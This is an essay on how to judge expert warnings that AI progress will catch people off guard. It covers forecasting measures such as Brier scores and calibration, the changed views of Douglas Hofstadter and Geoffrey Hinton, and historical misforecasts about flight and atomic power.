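# Expert warnings of being caught off guard by AI, and the record of experts underestimating technology

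## What it means to warn that AI will catch us off guard

People warn about artificial intelligence (AI) for different reasons, and a common one is surprise. The speaker expected some ability to take decades or never come, but it came within a few years, so the speaker concludes that more is on the way and that people are not ready for it. We call a warning surprise-based if its main reason is that progress was faster than the speaker, or experts in general, had expected. For example, in a 2023 interview transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said that the progress had "completely caught me off guard" and spoke of a tsunami that would catch all humanity off guard.

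Such warnings still make the news. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported for the site Defense One that experts think superintelligent AI (AI far beyond human ability) may arrive as soon as 2027. The headline puts the admission of error before the forecast. Such an admission is evidence that someone's expectations were wrong, but how much can be inferred from it about the coming years depends on facts that the warning usually leaves out.

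### What the warning rests on

Suppose three people speak on the same evening, and each warns that AI will soon do most legal work.

A veteran researcher says that in 2015 she told her students no program would draft a sound contract in their lifetimes. Programs now do this. Her warning is surprise-based because she underestimated AI then and expects to underestimate its other abilities too.

A younger colleague argues from how AI works that the ability to draft one kind of document should spread to others. Programs learn to draft from examples, law firms hold millions of every kind of document, and the training method is the same for a contract as for a will.

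Researchers define an AI's time horizon as the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. Suppose an analyst's chart shows that AI's time horizon on legal tasks has doubled every six months for three years and is now two hours. If the trend continued for two more years, four more doublings would bring it to 32 hours, or four working days.

A critic can answer the colleague by finding a false premise (perhaps good drafting depends on facts that no file contains) and the analyst by giving a reason why the doubling should stop. Neither answer depends on whether anyone was surprised. The veteran's warning rests almost entirely on her surprise, so the critic has to ask what she based her 2015 view on, what her colleagues thought at the time, and what she has changed since.

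Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, sort predictions by method. The methods include causal models, extrapolated trends, expert judgement and the "outside view", which means grouping a case with others like it and expecting the same pattern. The colleague uses a rough causal model, and the analyst extrapolates a trend. The veteran combines the outside view (forecasts like hers tend to predict advances too late) with expert judgement. This combination is awkward because her record is a reason to doubt her sense of timing, which the audience has to trust if she names a new date.

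Most real warnings mix surprise with other evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call the present speed-up of AI research by AI "very unexpected". But their case relies on an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. A quick way to tell which sort of warning one has is to remove the claim of surprise and see what argument remains. In this case, the argument would still depend on METR's figures.

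### The two inferences

When experts warn that AI will surprise us because it has before, listeners tend to conclude both that advances will come sooner than experts now predict and that we will be unprepared for them.

Past underestimates don't by themselves show that forecasters' current dates are too late, because the forecasters may already have corrected for them. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 expected some milestone in 2060, saw progress move faster than she had predicted, and in 2026 expects it in 2035. She has already moved her date forward by 25 years. To argue that the true date is before 2035, one needs evidence that corrections like hers are too small, such as a run of revised forecasts that also turned out too late. She might equally have overcorrected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, argues that nearly all forecasters,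 himself included, underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. He also reports that he had fixed two of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. If most forecasters learn like that, their old errors are weak evidence about their present dates. The errors also have to concern the same kind of event, since a forecaster who expected exam scores to improve too slowly may expect robots in hospitals too soon.

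The readiness inference judges how well people have prepared from what they believed, but the two can easily differ. An earthquake can surprise a city whose buildings were all designed to withstand one, while a village can know for years that its dam leaks and never find the money to repair it. The blog Eight to Late (2013) cites the year-2000 computer fault as a problem that people expected and handled through planning. Showing that a society will be unprepared requires naming the preparations it would need, finding out how long each takes, and comparing that with the notice it is likely to get.

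How much notice people get depends on which event they mean. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the moment a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, its wide deployment, and the start of its measurable effects on work, security or the economy. Even if the invention is a surprise, those effects may be years away, though Sarma and colleagues caution that software spreads quickly and that the long gaps seen with earlier technologies may not recur. They also note that defence planners prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on the odds. People can therefore be prepared for an event even if they badly misjudged its date, and they can fail to prepare for one that everyone expected.

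### The forecasting terms, with a small example

Testing either inference requires defining a few terms. A probability forecast gives a number for how likely an event is, rather than a yes or no. It becomes a resolved forecast once the outcome is known, and no one can score it before then. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems. Suppose that in January a forecaster gives, for each of five benchmarks, the probability that AI will reach a set score by December.

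| Benchmark | Probability given | Outcome (1 = reached) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Translation | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Chemistry | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Programming | 0.2 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Folding laundry | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The Brier score reduces such a record to one number, the average squared gap between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, or (1/N) Σ (*p* − *o*)². The five squared errors here add up to 1.11, so the score is 0.222. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst, and answering 0.5 to everything scores 0.25. More than half of this forecaster's total comes from one confident miss, on programming. Brier devised the score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He counted the errors on "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his original scores run from 0 to 2 and must be halved to compare them with modern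 ones.

Under Brier's rule, where lower scores are better, forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 100% instead, she can expect 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. Brier wrote that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he hopes to beat the system by using only zeros and ones.

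A score needs a comparison, usually with the base rate, which is how often something happens across a class of similar cases. AI reached three of the five targets, so a person who gave every target a probability of 0.6 would have scored 0.24. Our forecaster did slightly better. Nobody knows the year's frequency in advance, so in practice the base rate has to come from past records. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, compares people with two other simple baselines, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend.

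The Brier score doesn't show whether a forecaster expected too much progress or too little, and a warning about surprise is about that difference. A rough check is to add up the probabilities and compare the total with the number of successes. The probabilities add up to 2.5 and there were three successes, so the forecaster slightly underestimated progress, but five questions are far too few to draw a conclusion.

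Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 70% likely, about 70% of them happen. Measuring calibration requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known. Calibration alone shows only modest skill, since someone who always gives the correct base rate is also well calibrated.

Forecasts of dates are usually summarized by the median, which has two meanings. For a group, it is the middle answer. If five people say 2029, 2031, 2034, 2045 and 2090, the median is 2034, while the average is almost 2046 because one person gave a much later date. For a single forecaster, it is the date she thinks the event is equally likely to come before or after. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a 2026 survey summary, uses both meanings in one line about long software tasks: "the median expert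 gives a 50% probability of 2030 or earlier".

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should see events arrive before her median date half the time, so one early arrival is little reason to doubt her. Five in a row would have a 3% chance if they were independent, but AI milestones are not, because one advance can bring several forward together. An arrival before the year by which she gave it a 10% chance is a much better reason for doubt than an arrival before her median, so it helps to have the rest of her distribution. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked half its respondents for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. It gave the other half fixed years and asked for the probabilities, a wording that tends to produce later dates.

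Many AI forecasts come from researchers in the field, who, as Grace and colleagues themselves note, are experts in AI and not in forecasting. This matters because, according to Armstrong and colleagues, expert judgement is poor where feedback is late or missing, and people who predict distant AI milestones get almost none. Superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, have had feedback, but on other subjects, mostly world events.

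High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a common forecasting target, but its definition varies. In researcher surveys, it means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues tell respondents to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. An older survey asked only about a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical person, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes its own wording as more demanding. Sarma and colleagues call both HLMI, so readers have to check which definition a forecast date refers to.

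Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term still. It generally means AI that matches people across most mental work, but the details vary by author. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of most economically valuable work. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), mean human-level AI and explicitly set economic value aside. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recalls the dispute over "sparks" of AGI in a 2023 model, in which people largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted. AGI can therefore arrive "early" because someone adopted a less demanding definition. Sarma and colleagues think forecasting platforms are especially prone to this because they need criteria narrow enough to settle, and narrower criteria are easier to meet.

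The last term is selection bias, the error of judging from cases picked because they are memorable or fit the point. Warnings based on surprise are unusually prone to it. Suppose 100 experts forecast when some event will happen, and their median dates scatter evenly around the true date. The event will come earlier than about fifty of them predicted, and those fifty can truthfully say that progress was faster than they expected. The experts who expected it sooner have no change of mind to describe, so journalists interview ten of the surprised fifty. The interviews seem to show that experts underestimate the speed of progress, even though the 100 forecasts were not biased in either direction.

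### Three ways of being surprised

An event is surprising only when it goes against an expectation, so low probability alone is not enough. *Caplan on surprise* illustrates this with a hand of cards. Any particular five cards from a shuffled pack have about a one in 2.6 million chance of being dealt, but the player who picks them up is not surprised. An event can go against an expectation by happening early, by coming about in an unexpected way, or by happening at all.

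An engineer in 2010 might have expected machines to translate novels well by 2040, using grammar rules handwritten by linguists. If those rules work by 2025, he underestimated the speed of progress and should reconsider the dates of his other predictions.

If good translation arrives in exactly 2040, but from programs that learned from raw text, the engineer will have predicted the date correctly and still be surprised by the method. Clegg calls such cases "expected events that take unexpected shapes" in *Clues, Cues and Complexity*, a paper on surprise in organisations. The engineer relied on the wrong warning sign. He had been watching the grammar rules, saw little progress, and felt safe. This kind of surprise supports the readiness inference much better than the timing one.

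Now suppose the engineer had believed that no machine could ever translate a novel, because translation requires a life lived among people. When a machine does it, he has to give up the forecast, the reason behind it, and anything else he based on that reason. He can't just update the forecast, because a probability of zero stays at zero whatever Bayes factor (how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another) he applies. The engineer had at least considered the event, but Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) describe a more extreme case, events "not even imagined as possibilities before being revealed".

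### Judging a warning step by step

The order below is based on the procedure of Armstrong and colleagues. They first extract a claim that could turn out false, then look for its hidden assumptions and assess the evidence and the expert's reliability.

1. Split the warning into separate claims. For each, write down what is supposed to happen, by when, under which definition and with what probability. Keep claims about timing apart from claims about harm and readiness.
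2. Find what the speaker predicted before, in the words of the time. Memory is no substitute, because people misremember their past forecasts as better than they were. Then settle whether the event came early, by an unexpected route, or against a "never".
3. Compare the miss with the base rate, first for forecasts about technology and then for forecasts about AI. Use collections that nobody assembled to prove a point, and count the forecasts that were too fast along with those that were too slow.
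4. Look at resolved forecasts from people who had already had a chance to correct themselves. The timing inference depends on these more than on famous old blunders.
5. Find out why the forecasts missed, and whether that cause is still at work.
6. Work out how far the surprise should move a probability, starting from what forecasters say today and not from what they said before it.
7. Decide what to prepare as a separate question, from how long each preparation takes and what it costs to act too soon or too late.

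## Separating the claims in Hofstadter's warning

Hofstadter published his expectations about AI decades ago, so readers can check what he believed before progress surprised him. His 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, about minds, machines and self-reference, won a Pulitzer Prize and drew many young readers into AI research. Near the end, he answered ten questions about the future of AI, calling his answers speculations that might change as the field developed.

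### What he believed from 1979 to 2023

One of the questions was whether any program would ever beat every human at chess. He guessed that one might, but that any such program would have general intelligence and might turn down a game because it preferred to talk about poetry. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on being able to "jump out of the system", meaning to stop following the rules of a task and look at the task from outside, and that a program with this ability could use it on anything.

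Hofstadter's guess was reasonable at the time. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a program would be world chess champion within ten years, yet in the mid-1970s the best programs still played like good amateurs. Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion, had persuaded Hofstadter that strong players recognize patterns while programs search through moves, and that programs without this skill would never catch up.

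In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue, which relied on fast search, won the opening game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hofstadter said he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't, much as one can fly without flapping wings. He thought music and literature were different because they need emotional depth, and he would find it "a terrible thing" if a computer produced them at an artistic level. Kasparov won that match but lost the rematch in 1997.

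Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reread the 1979 passage after the first match. His *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* called the speculation "thoroughly disproved", since Deep Blue couldn't even answer the question "What is checkmate?" But he thought Hofstadter was right at a deeper level, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game to find the program's weaknesses. Davis added that this deeper point would hold even if a later program beat everyone. Hofstadter kept the core of his view. In a later essay he wrote that he could easily imagine thought in silicon, but did not expect full human intelligence to come from "something far simpler, architecturally speaking, than a human brain", a belief he lost in 2023.

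A music program called EMI troubled Hofstadter more than Deep Blue had. At the Eastman School of Music, he had a pianist play two mazurkas, one by Chopin and one composed by EMI in his style, and many of the faculty mistook EMI's piece for the real Chopin. In 2007 he told an interviewer that progress was "a little faster than I would have thought", although he had seen nothing that resembled a human mind.

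In May 2014, Hofstadter spoke to about twenty Google engineers. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and his former doctoral student, attended and describes the meeting in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. Her quotations come from an interview with him afterwards, and she says they match the talk. "I am terrified. Terrified," he said. He admitted that he had been "dead wrong" about chess. He strongly doubted the Singularity, the idea that AI will improve itself until it rapidly passes human intelligence, but the scenarios still disturbed him. "We'll be completely caught off guard," he said. Several of the engineers expected human-level AI within 30 years and saw nothing frightening in it. Mitchell had assumed it would take more than a century.

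Hofstadter continued to sound dismissive in public. The columnist David Brooks, in *‘Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed’* (2023), recalls a 2018 essay in which Hofstadter wrote that Google Translate "doesn't even know that words stand for things". In 2022 Hofstadter examined GPT-3, a large language model (a program that learns to predict the next word of a text), and found "no concepts behind the GPT-3 scenes". The forum post *douglas hoftstadter concerned about ai xrisk* points out that GPT-4, released the next year, answered some of his trick questions correctly.

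In a June 2023 interview, Hofstadter said he had once thought it would take hundreds of years for a machine to come anywhere near the human mind, and that his core beliefs were collapsing.

### What he has said since

In an essay he published in *The Atlantic* that July, Hofstadter criticized a text a reader had sent him, in which GPT-4, writing as him, explained why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. According to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023), he called it "a travesty from top to bottom" and argued that trusting such systems as authorities would undermine truth itself. The web note *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023) shows that the essay also describes the models as "repellent and threatening to humanity", so he was still afraid, but of a different harm from the one in the interview. The harm in the essay comes from people trusting machines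 that are worse than they sound, and evidence for it isn't evidence for the harm he feared in the interview, which comes from machines that are better than people.

Hofstadter's fear has lasted. When Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, asked whether ChatGPT still scared him, he said yes, along with all the rest of today's AI. He also said that around 1993 he had titled an essay on humanity's successors "Who will be we, in 2493?" A few years later he changed the year to 2093, and in 2025 he wondered about 2033, shrinking the distance from 500 years to about 100 and then to 8. But in the same answer he said he couldn't give a time frame, so it would be a mistake to score the title as a forecast.

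Two other statements Hofstadter made in 2025 are hard to fit together. Marcus, in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, reprinted his letter to a reader who believed that chatbots had become conscious. Hofstadter found nothing like genuine thinking in the passages the reader had sent. He attributed the reader's belief to the Eliza effect, people's habit of crediting a program with a mind because its text is fluent. A few months later, he said of the same kind of system in an interview for *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking* (Somers, 2025), "You could say they are thinking, just in a somewhat alien way." One could reconcile the two statements by separating thinking from having a self, but he had told Brooks in 2023 that where there is thinking there is some consciousness.

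Hofstadter also told Horgan that his theory of the self still explains what consciousness is, so not all of his beliefs collapsed. He gave up his estimate of how complicated a machine must be before it can do what people do.

### Four claims in one interview

The 2023 interview mixes at least four claims, and a listener can accept some of them without the rest:

1. My model of the mind was wrong.
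2. Machines may soon surpass us.
3. Humanity will not be ready.
4. This is terrible.

To support the first claim, Hofstadter needs an earlier statement of what his model ruled out and a machine that does it anyway. He has both, since the 1979 speculation is in print and in the interview he names chess, Go, translation and poetry as goals that machines have reached. The main doubt is whether the machines think or only perform. Mitchell knows his ideas well, but unlike him, she still argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that AI doesn't think or reason as people do. But his model also implied limits on what machines could do, and machines have passed some of them, however one defines thinking.

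The second claim needs support from a measured trend, a mechanism, or forecasts from people with a good record. Hofstadter offers the list of fallen goals and says that progress is accelerating, but gives no rate. He adds that GPT-4 can do in a second what takes him an hour and that it knows far more than he does, but calculators were already faster than people and encyclopedias already held more facts. His best evidence is his remark to Brooks that AI now found the essence of a situation all the time, when two years earlier it could not do so reliably. He has long held that intelligence consists of finding that essence, mostly by analogy, and other people can test whether AI has improved at it.

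Part of Hofstadter says machines will surpass us in 5 years, part says 20, and part has no idea. He gives no probabilities, so nobody can score the forecast, and almost any outcome would fit it. Suppose we give each part a third of the weight, and let "no idea" mean anything from immediately to never. The chance that machines surpass us is then between 33% and 67% by 2028, and between 67% and 100% by 2043.

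Later events have favored the five-year estimate in Hofstadter's warning. Aaronson (2026) writes in *LLMs and self-referentiality* that AI now outperforms most humans at most intellectual tasks that are well-defined enough to judge. Still, a listener in 2023 could not have known from the interview which part of the warning to believe.

The third claim depends on whether preparing would take longer than the notice people get, but Hofstadter names no preparations. He gives only his own surprise and that of "many, many people". His images also imply different problems. A tsunami catches people who didn't see it coming. But the driver he described to Horgan in 2025 can see the thick fog he has entered, and pushes harder on the accelerator for fun as it gets thicker. If humanity resembles this driver, the problem is recklessness, and more warnings may not help much. In the 2023 interview, he compared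 AI to fire and said that we may already have set the forest alight and that he saw no way back. If so, it is too late to prevent the fire, and people should prepare to limit the damage.

The fourth claim is partly a value judgement, so evidence can settle only the part about what will happen. Hofstadter says it is "certainly conceivable" that the machines destroy us, but doesn't describe how. If they don't, he expects them to become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. He also says that being overtaken might be all right if it took hundreds of years, which makes much of this claim depend on the second.

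In 2014, Mitchell thought Hofstadter was also afraid that intelligence and creativity would turn out to be too easy to produce, a "bag of tricks". That would distress him even if every machine were harmless. His conversation with Somers supports her reading. He said that the mechanisms of creativity were a holy grail for him when he was young, but "now I want it to remain a mystery." People who never thought human worth depended on being hard to imitate can accept everything he says about the machines without feeling terror.

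### Why a one-way network surprised him

The first of the four claims is the most informative because Hofstadter says exactly what he got wrong. In a feed-forward neural network, signals pass through layers of simple units from first to last and never back. Brains are full of return connections, and Hofstadter built his theory of the self on a "strange loop", which arises, roughly, when a system represents itself and that representation affects what the system does. He told the interviewer that he would never have expected deep thinking from a network that "only goes in one direction". He said this made no sense to him, and "that just shows that I'm naive."

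We learn more from a refuted theory than from a missed date. Hofstadter had a reason for expecting machines to progress slowly, and he based his late dates for translation, music and conversation on that same reason. When a reason like that fails, every date that rests on it loses support, including dates for abilities that no machine has yet shown. If he had only guessed in 1979 that a program would become chess champion in 2020, Deep Blue would have shown that his guess was 23 years too late, and he could have changed that date and perhaps adjusted a few others.

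It doesn't show when the remaining abilities will arrive, though. Someone who has lost a reason to expect them late should spread his probability more widely, with more on early dates and some still on late ones, rather than simply expect them soon. "Five years, twenty years, I have no idea" fairly describes such a spread, even if it is useless for scoring.

People can also keep a theory by deciding that the machine's task never needed thought. Hofstadter did this with chess in 1996, and his verdict on Google Translate in 2018 was similar. By 2023 he had stopped doing this, and he asked Brooks how anyone can say that a program lacks understanding if it does these tasks in ways that make sense. In his judgment, then, GPT-4 is stronger evidence against his old view than Deep Blue was.

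One technical reply to his puzzlement is that language models run in one direction while producing each word, but loop from one word to the next. The model passes the text so far through its layers once and outputs a token, which is a word or part of a word. The program adds this token to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. A model with 100 layers can therefore take only 100 steps in a row to produce its first token, but its 500th token may come at the end of a chain of 50,000 steps.

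Later runs can use intermediate results from earlier ones, but only the chosen token travels from the top of the network back to the bottom. If the model chooses among 100,000 tokens, each choice carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6). This process is closer to a person thinking by writing notes and rereading them than to loops between neurons.

Hofstadter may therefore have conceded too much about loops. But his prediction that a simple architecture would not be enough still looks wrong, because feeding a word back in is about as simple as a loop can get. Aaronson doesn't count this as self-reference and calls it "just dynamical feedback". He argues that nobody had to build self-reference into these models, because their ability to talk about themselves came with their ability to talk about everything else. He grants that nothing in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* rules out strange loops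 emerging in training without anyone designing them, but he doubts that anyone who hadn't grown up on the book would find this a useful way to think about language models. His doubt seems right as long as nobody has said what such a loop would look like inside a network or how to find one.

### Whether his record counts against him

By his own account Hofstadter was wrong about chess, and he underestimated what language models would soon do, which is reason to doubt his warning now. Brooks took the warning seriously because he thinks Hofstadter understands the human mind "as well as anybody", and he came away believing much less firmly that AI is only a tool. But Hofstadter's message was that his understanding of the mind had failed, so believing him gives us even less reason to defer to him about what comes next.

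Hofstadter's defenders can answer that his warning contradicts his own life's work. He spent decades arguing that minds are deep and that most AI research had little to do with them. He had a strong motive to explain GPT-4 away, and he knew how, since he had done it with Deep Blue. He would hate for his warning to be true, so we can at least assume he means it.

Hofstadter's change of mind is therefore good evidence for the first claim. It is much weaker evidence for the second, because admitting an old mistake doesn't make someone better at predicting dates. He was too sure that machines were far behind, and he could now be too sure that they are about to overtake us. His past errors about AI were mostly in expecting progress to be slower than it was, but we can't adjust his forecast for this because he doesn't give a date.

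Hofstadter's fear of AI is much older than GPT-4. Somers calls GPT-4 his "conversion moment", which is fair for his opinion of what the machines can do. But he organized symposia on superintelligent machines in 1999 and 2000, EMI frightened him, and nine years before the interview he told Google's engineers that he was terrified. Mitchell said in a 2022 podcast that Hofstadter hadn't believed the Singularity would happen but had worried about it anyway. Much of his terror therefore predates GPT-4 and shouldn't be counted as evidence about it. The change in 2023 was that he had come to think the thing he feared was likely.

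### Hinton's change of mind

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the methods behind today's neural networks, publicly changed his mind a few weeks before Hofstadter did. He left Google so that he could speak about the dangers. *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) quotes him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines will become more intelligent than people. His warning also came from surprise, but his surprise was narrower than Hofstadter's because he already believed in the technology. In 2020 he had told a journalist that deep learning would be able to do everything. He had not expected that the digital version might be better than the brain, and he gave three reasons for thinking so.

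He began by comparing the brain, which has about 100 trillion connections, with the technology behind ChatGPT, which has between 500 billion and a trillion, or 100 to 200 times fewer. Yet he said GPT-4 knows "hundreds of times more" than any one person, which suggested to him that it may have a much better way of learning. The comparison is rough, because a brain also uses its connections to see, walk and keep a body alive, and nobody has a good unit for measuring knowledge.

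He also argued that trained models pick up new things quickly, much as a professional physicist absorbs a new result faster than a school student. The evidence is mixed. Somers notes that GPT-4 saw trillions of words in training, while children become fluent after a few million. Counting from birth, people learn far more from each word. It is still an open question whether a trained model beats a trained person on a new task, but an experiment can answer it by giving both the same few examples.

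His third reason is that digital systems can share what they learn. A trained network is a long list of numbers, the strengths of its connections, and a computer can copy the list exactly. If a thousand copies study different material, engineers can combine the changes and give every copy the result. People pass on what they know through speech and writing, which is slow and loses a great deal. This difference would exist even if nobody had been surprised by AI. Somers points out, however, that a model's connections stay frozen after training and that chatbots rely on written notes about their users. The copies therefore share what they learn during training, but not from one conversation to the next.

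Hinton's warning gives a listener more to check than Hofstadter's. Apart from his surprise, Hinton offers three arguments, each with premises that a critic can attack, while Hofstadter offers his list of fallen goals, what he told Brooks about analogies, and the puzzle about one-way networks. Hofstadter's change of mind is better documented, because he had published the theory that failed. Neither warning is much use for predicting dates. None of Hinton's reasons implies a year, and his 2016 forecast that AI would soon replace radiologists was far too early.

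Hinton has kept up the warning, and KUAR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026) records that he addressed a briefing for US senators in September 2026. He was also more specific than Hofstadter about harm and readiness. In 2023 he named election manipulation and war as dangers and suggested a global agreement modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997. Hamilton could test this proposal because it named a precedent, and pointed out that the convention had not prevented chlorine and sarin attacks on Syrian civilians in 2017 and 2018. Hofstadter's interview contains no proposal that could be tested this way.

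## Checking the history of technology forecasts without picking cases

Hofstadter and Hinton both expected too little of machines, but we can't work out how often experts err from two cases. People who base warnings on surprise often turn to history for more evidence. They argue that experts once said nobody would fly and that atomic energy was moonshine, so today's doubts about AI are probably wrong too. These stories are mostly true, though less simple than they sound. Whether they support a general rule depends on all the forecasts that people don't retell.

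### Newcomb and Wilbur Wright on flight

Simon Newcomb, one of the most respected American astronomers of his day, based his case against flying machines on a calculation. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), he asked readers to imagine two machines of the same shape, one twice as long, wide and high as the other. The larger has 2³ = 8 times the weight but only 2² = 4 times the wing area, so each square metre of its wings must hold up twice the load. Newcomb concluded that the smallest machines would fly first. He expected a watchmaker to build the first successful one, and expected it to carry "nothing heavier than an insect". He thought carrying a man would take "some new metal or some new force".

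The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't rule out flight. A wing's lift grows with the square of its speed, so a wing with twice the load needs only √2 ≈ 1.4 times the speed. A bigger machine of the same shape therefore has to fly faster, which takes more engine power but isn't impossible. Engineers can also change the shape. Newcomb wanted a metal sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick that would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. An aluminium sheet of that size has a volume of 0.4 cubic metres and weighs about 1.1 tonnes, which is close to his limit, but it would be floppy. The Wright brothers stretched cloth over two light wooden wings, one above the other, and got the stiffness from struts and wires.

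On 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew, Newcomb raised another difficulty in a magazine article excerpted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024). He asked how a pilot could ever land when only speed holds the machine up: "Once he stops he falls a dead mass." In practice, a pilot descends until the wheels or skids are almost on the ground and loses the last of the speed there.

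Newcomb was less dismissive of flight than the legend suggests. Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* includes passages from the same article in which he denies that his conclusion follows necessarily from past experience. He also says the twentieth century will quite likely find natural forces that carry people between continents faster than a bird. So he doubted flight by known means more than flight itself. Yet in a 1906 collection of his essays, published after the Wrights had flown, he still calls the case against a practical machine made from known materials and forces as complete as such a case can be. Many books also quote him as calling flight "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible", but the line has no known source.

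Wilbur Wright knew far more about flying, and in 1901 he was nearly as pessimistic. That summer's glider produced too little lift, and the brothers considered their experiments a failure even though they had set a distance record for gliding. In his own account, quoted in *Not within a Thousand Years*, he predicted that people would fly one day but that it would "not be within our lifetime". When he accepted a medal in Paris in 1908, he remembered the figure as 50 years, according to the collection Aviation Quotations. He was 34 in 1901, so these two versions roughly agree. Orville later remembered "a thousand years", and Time attributes that version to Wilbur. Unlike most remembered forecasts, this one became less accurate as it was retold, probably because people prefer to repeat a bigger mistake.

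Wilbur was as close to the problem as anyone in 1901, but his forecast was wrong by almost half a century. He had based it on a season of failures whose cause he hadn't found. The brothers suspected the published figures for lift, and that autumn they tested small model wings in a home-made wind tunnel. They found that the figures were too high and that a single error in a formula had caused much of their difficulty. They then used their results to design better wings.

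Neither man foresaw what aircraft would be good for. Newcomb doubted that flying from Boston to New York could ever be quicker or cheaper than taking the train. The Wrights said in an early newspaper report, headed *Another Hope Fading*, that their machine would not revolutionize transport and would mainly be used in war and to reach inaccessible places.

### What Rutherford meant by moonshine

Ernest Rutherford discovered the atomic nucleus and led the Cambridge laboratory where, in 1932, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium atoms with a beam of protons. In September 1933, Rutherford told the British Association for the Advancement of Science what he thought of atomic power. Reports of the speech all differ somewhat, and whether he was wrong depends on which report is accurate.

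*The Times*, as quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), reported Rutherford as saying that on average no one could expect to gain energy "in this way", and that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote a more careful version, limited to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge. A 1939 biography has him add that we are unlikely ever to control atomic energy to a commercially valuable extent. A telegraphed report in a New Zealand newspaper, the Evening Star's *Marsh of Science* (1933), went further and said that experiments had proved hopes of atomic power to be moonshine.

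The careful version was correct, but the biography's version turned out to be wrong within about two decades. A team under Enrico Fermi ran the first nuclear reactor on 2 December 1942, and power stations were selling nuclear electricity in the 1950s. People who use the story as a warning nearly always mean the version with "ever", or one like it.

Rutherford had good technical reasons for his doubt. Each split lithium nucleus released about 17 million electron volts, a huge amount for one atom, but only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the machine used 10⁸ × 10⁶ = 10¹⁴ electron volts for every 1.7 × 10⁷ released, or almost six million times as much. Better aim would have helped, but no plausible improvement could have closed a gap that large.

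Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin that spring and had not yet worked on the nucleus, read about the speech in a newspaper, as he recalls in *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968). He was crossing Southampton Row in London when it occurred to him that some element might absorb one neutron and give off two. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them, and in a large enough mass each splitting would cause others. After *n* rounds one neutron becomes 2ⁿ, and about 80 rounds are enough to split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium. This made Rutherford's calculation irrelevant, because the experimenter has to supply only the first neutron. The BBC's *A Point of View* notes that Szilard told the story twice with slightly different details, so he may have added the traffic light in hindsight. But the patent record doesn't depend on his memory, and it shows that he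 first applied for a patent on a chain reaction in March 1934.

Historians disagree about whether Rutherford believed what he said. John Jenkin, whose argument Backreaction summarizes, thinks Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and deliberately played down the prospect to delay it. Some evidence supports this view. In 1916 Rutherford publicly hoped that nobody would release the atom's energy until people had learned to live in peace, and Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also says he feared an early release. Around 1930 he privately told the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that work on nuclear transformations might one day matter for the country's defence. In a 1936 lecture he said that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities", if someone could produce them in quantity with little energy.

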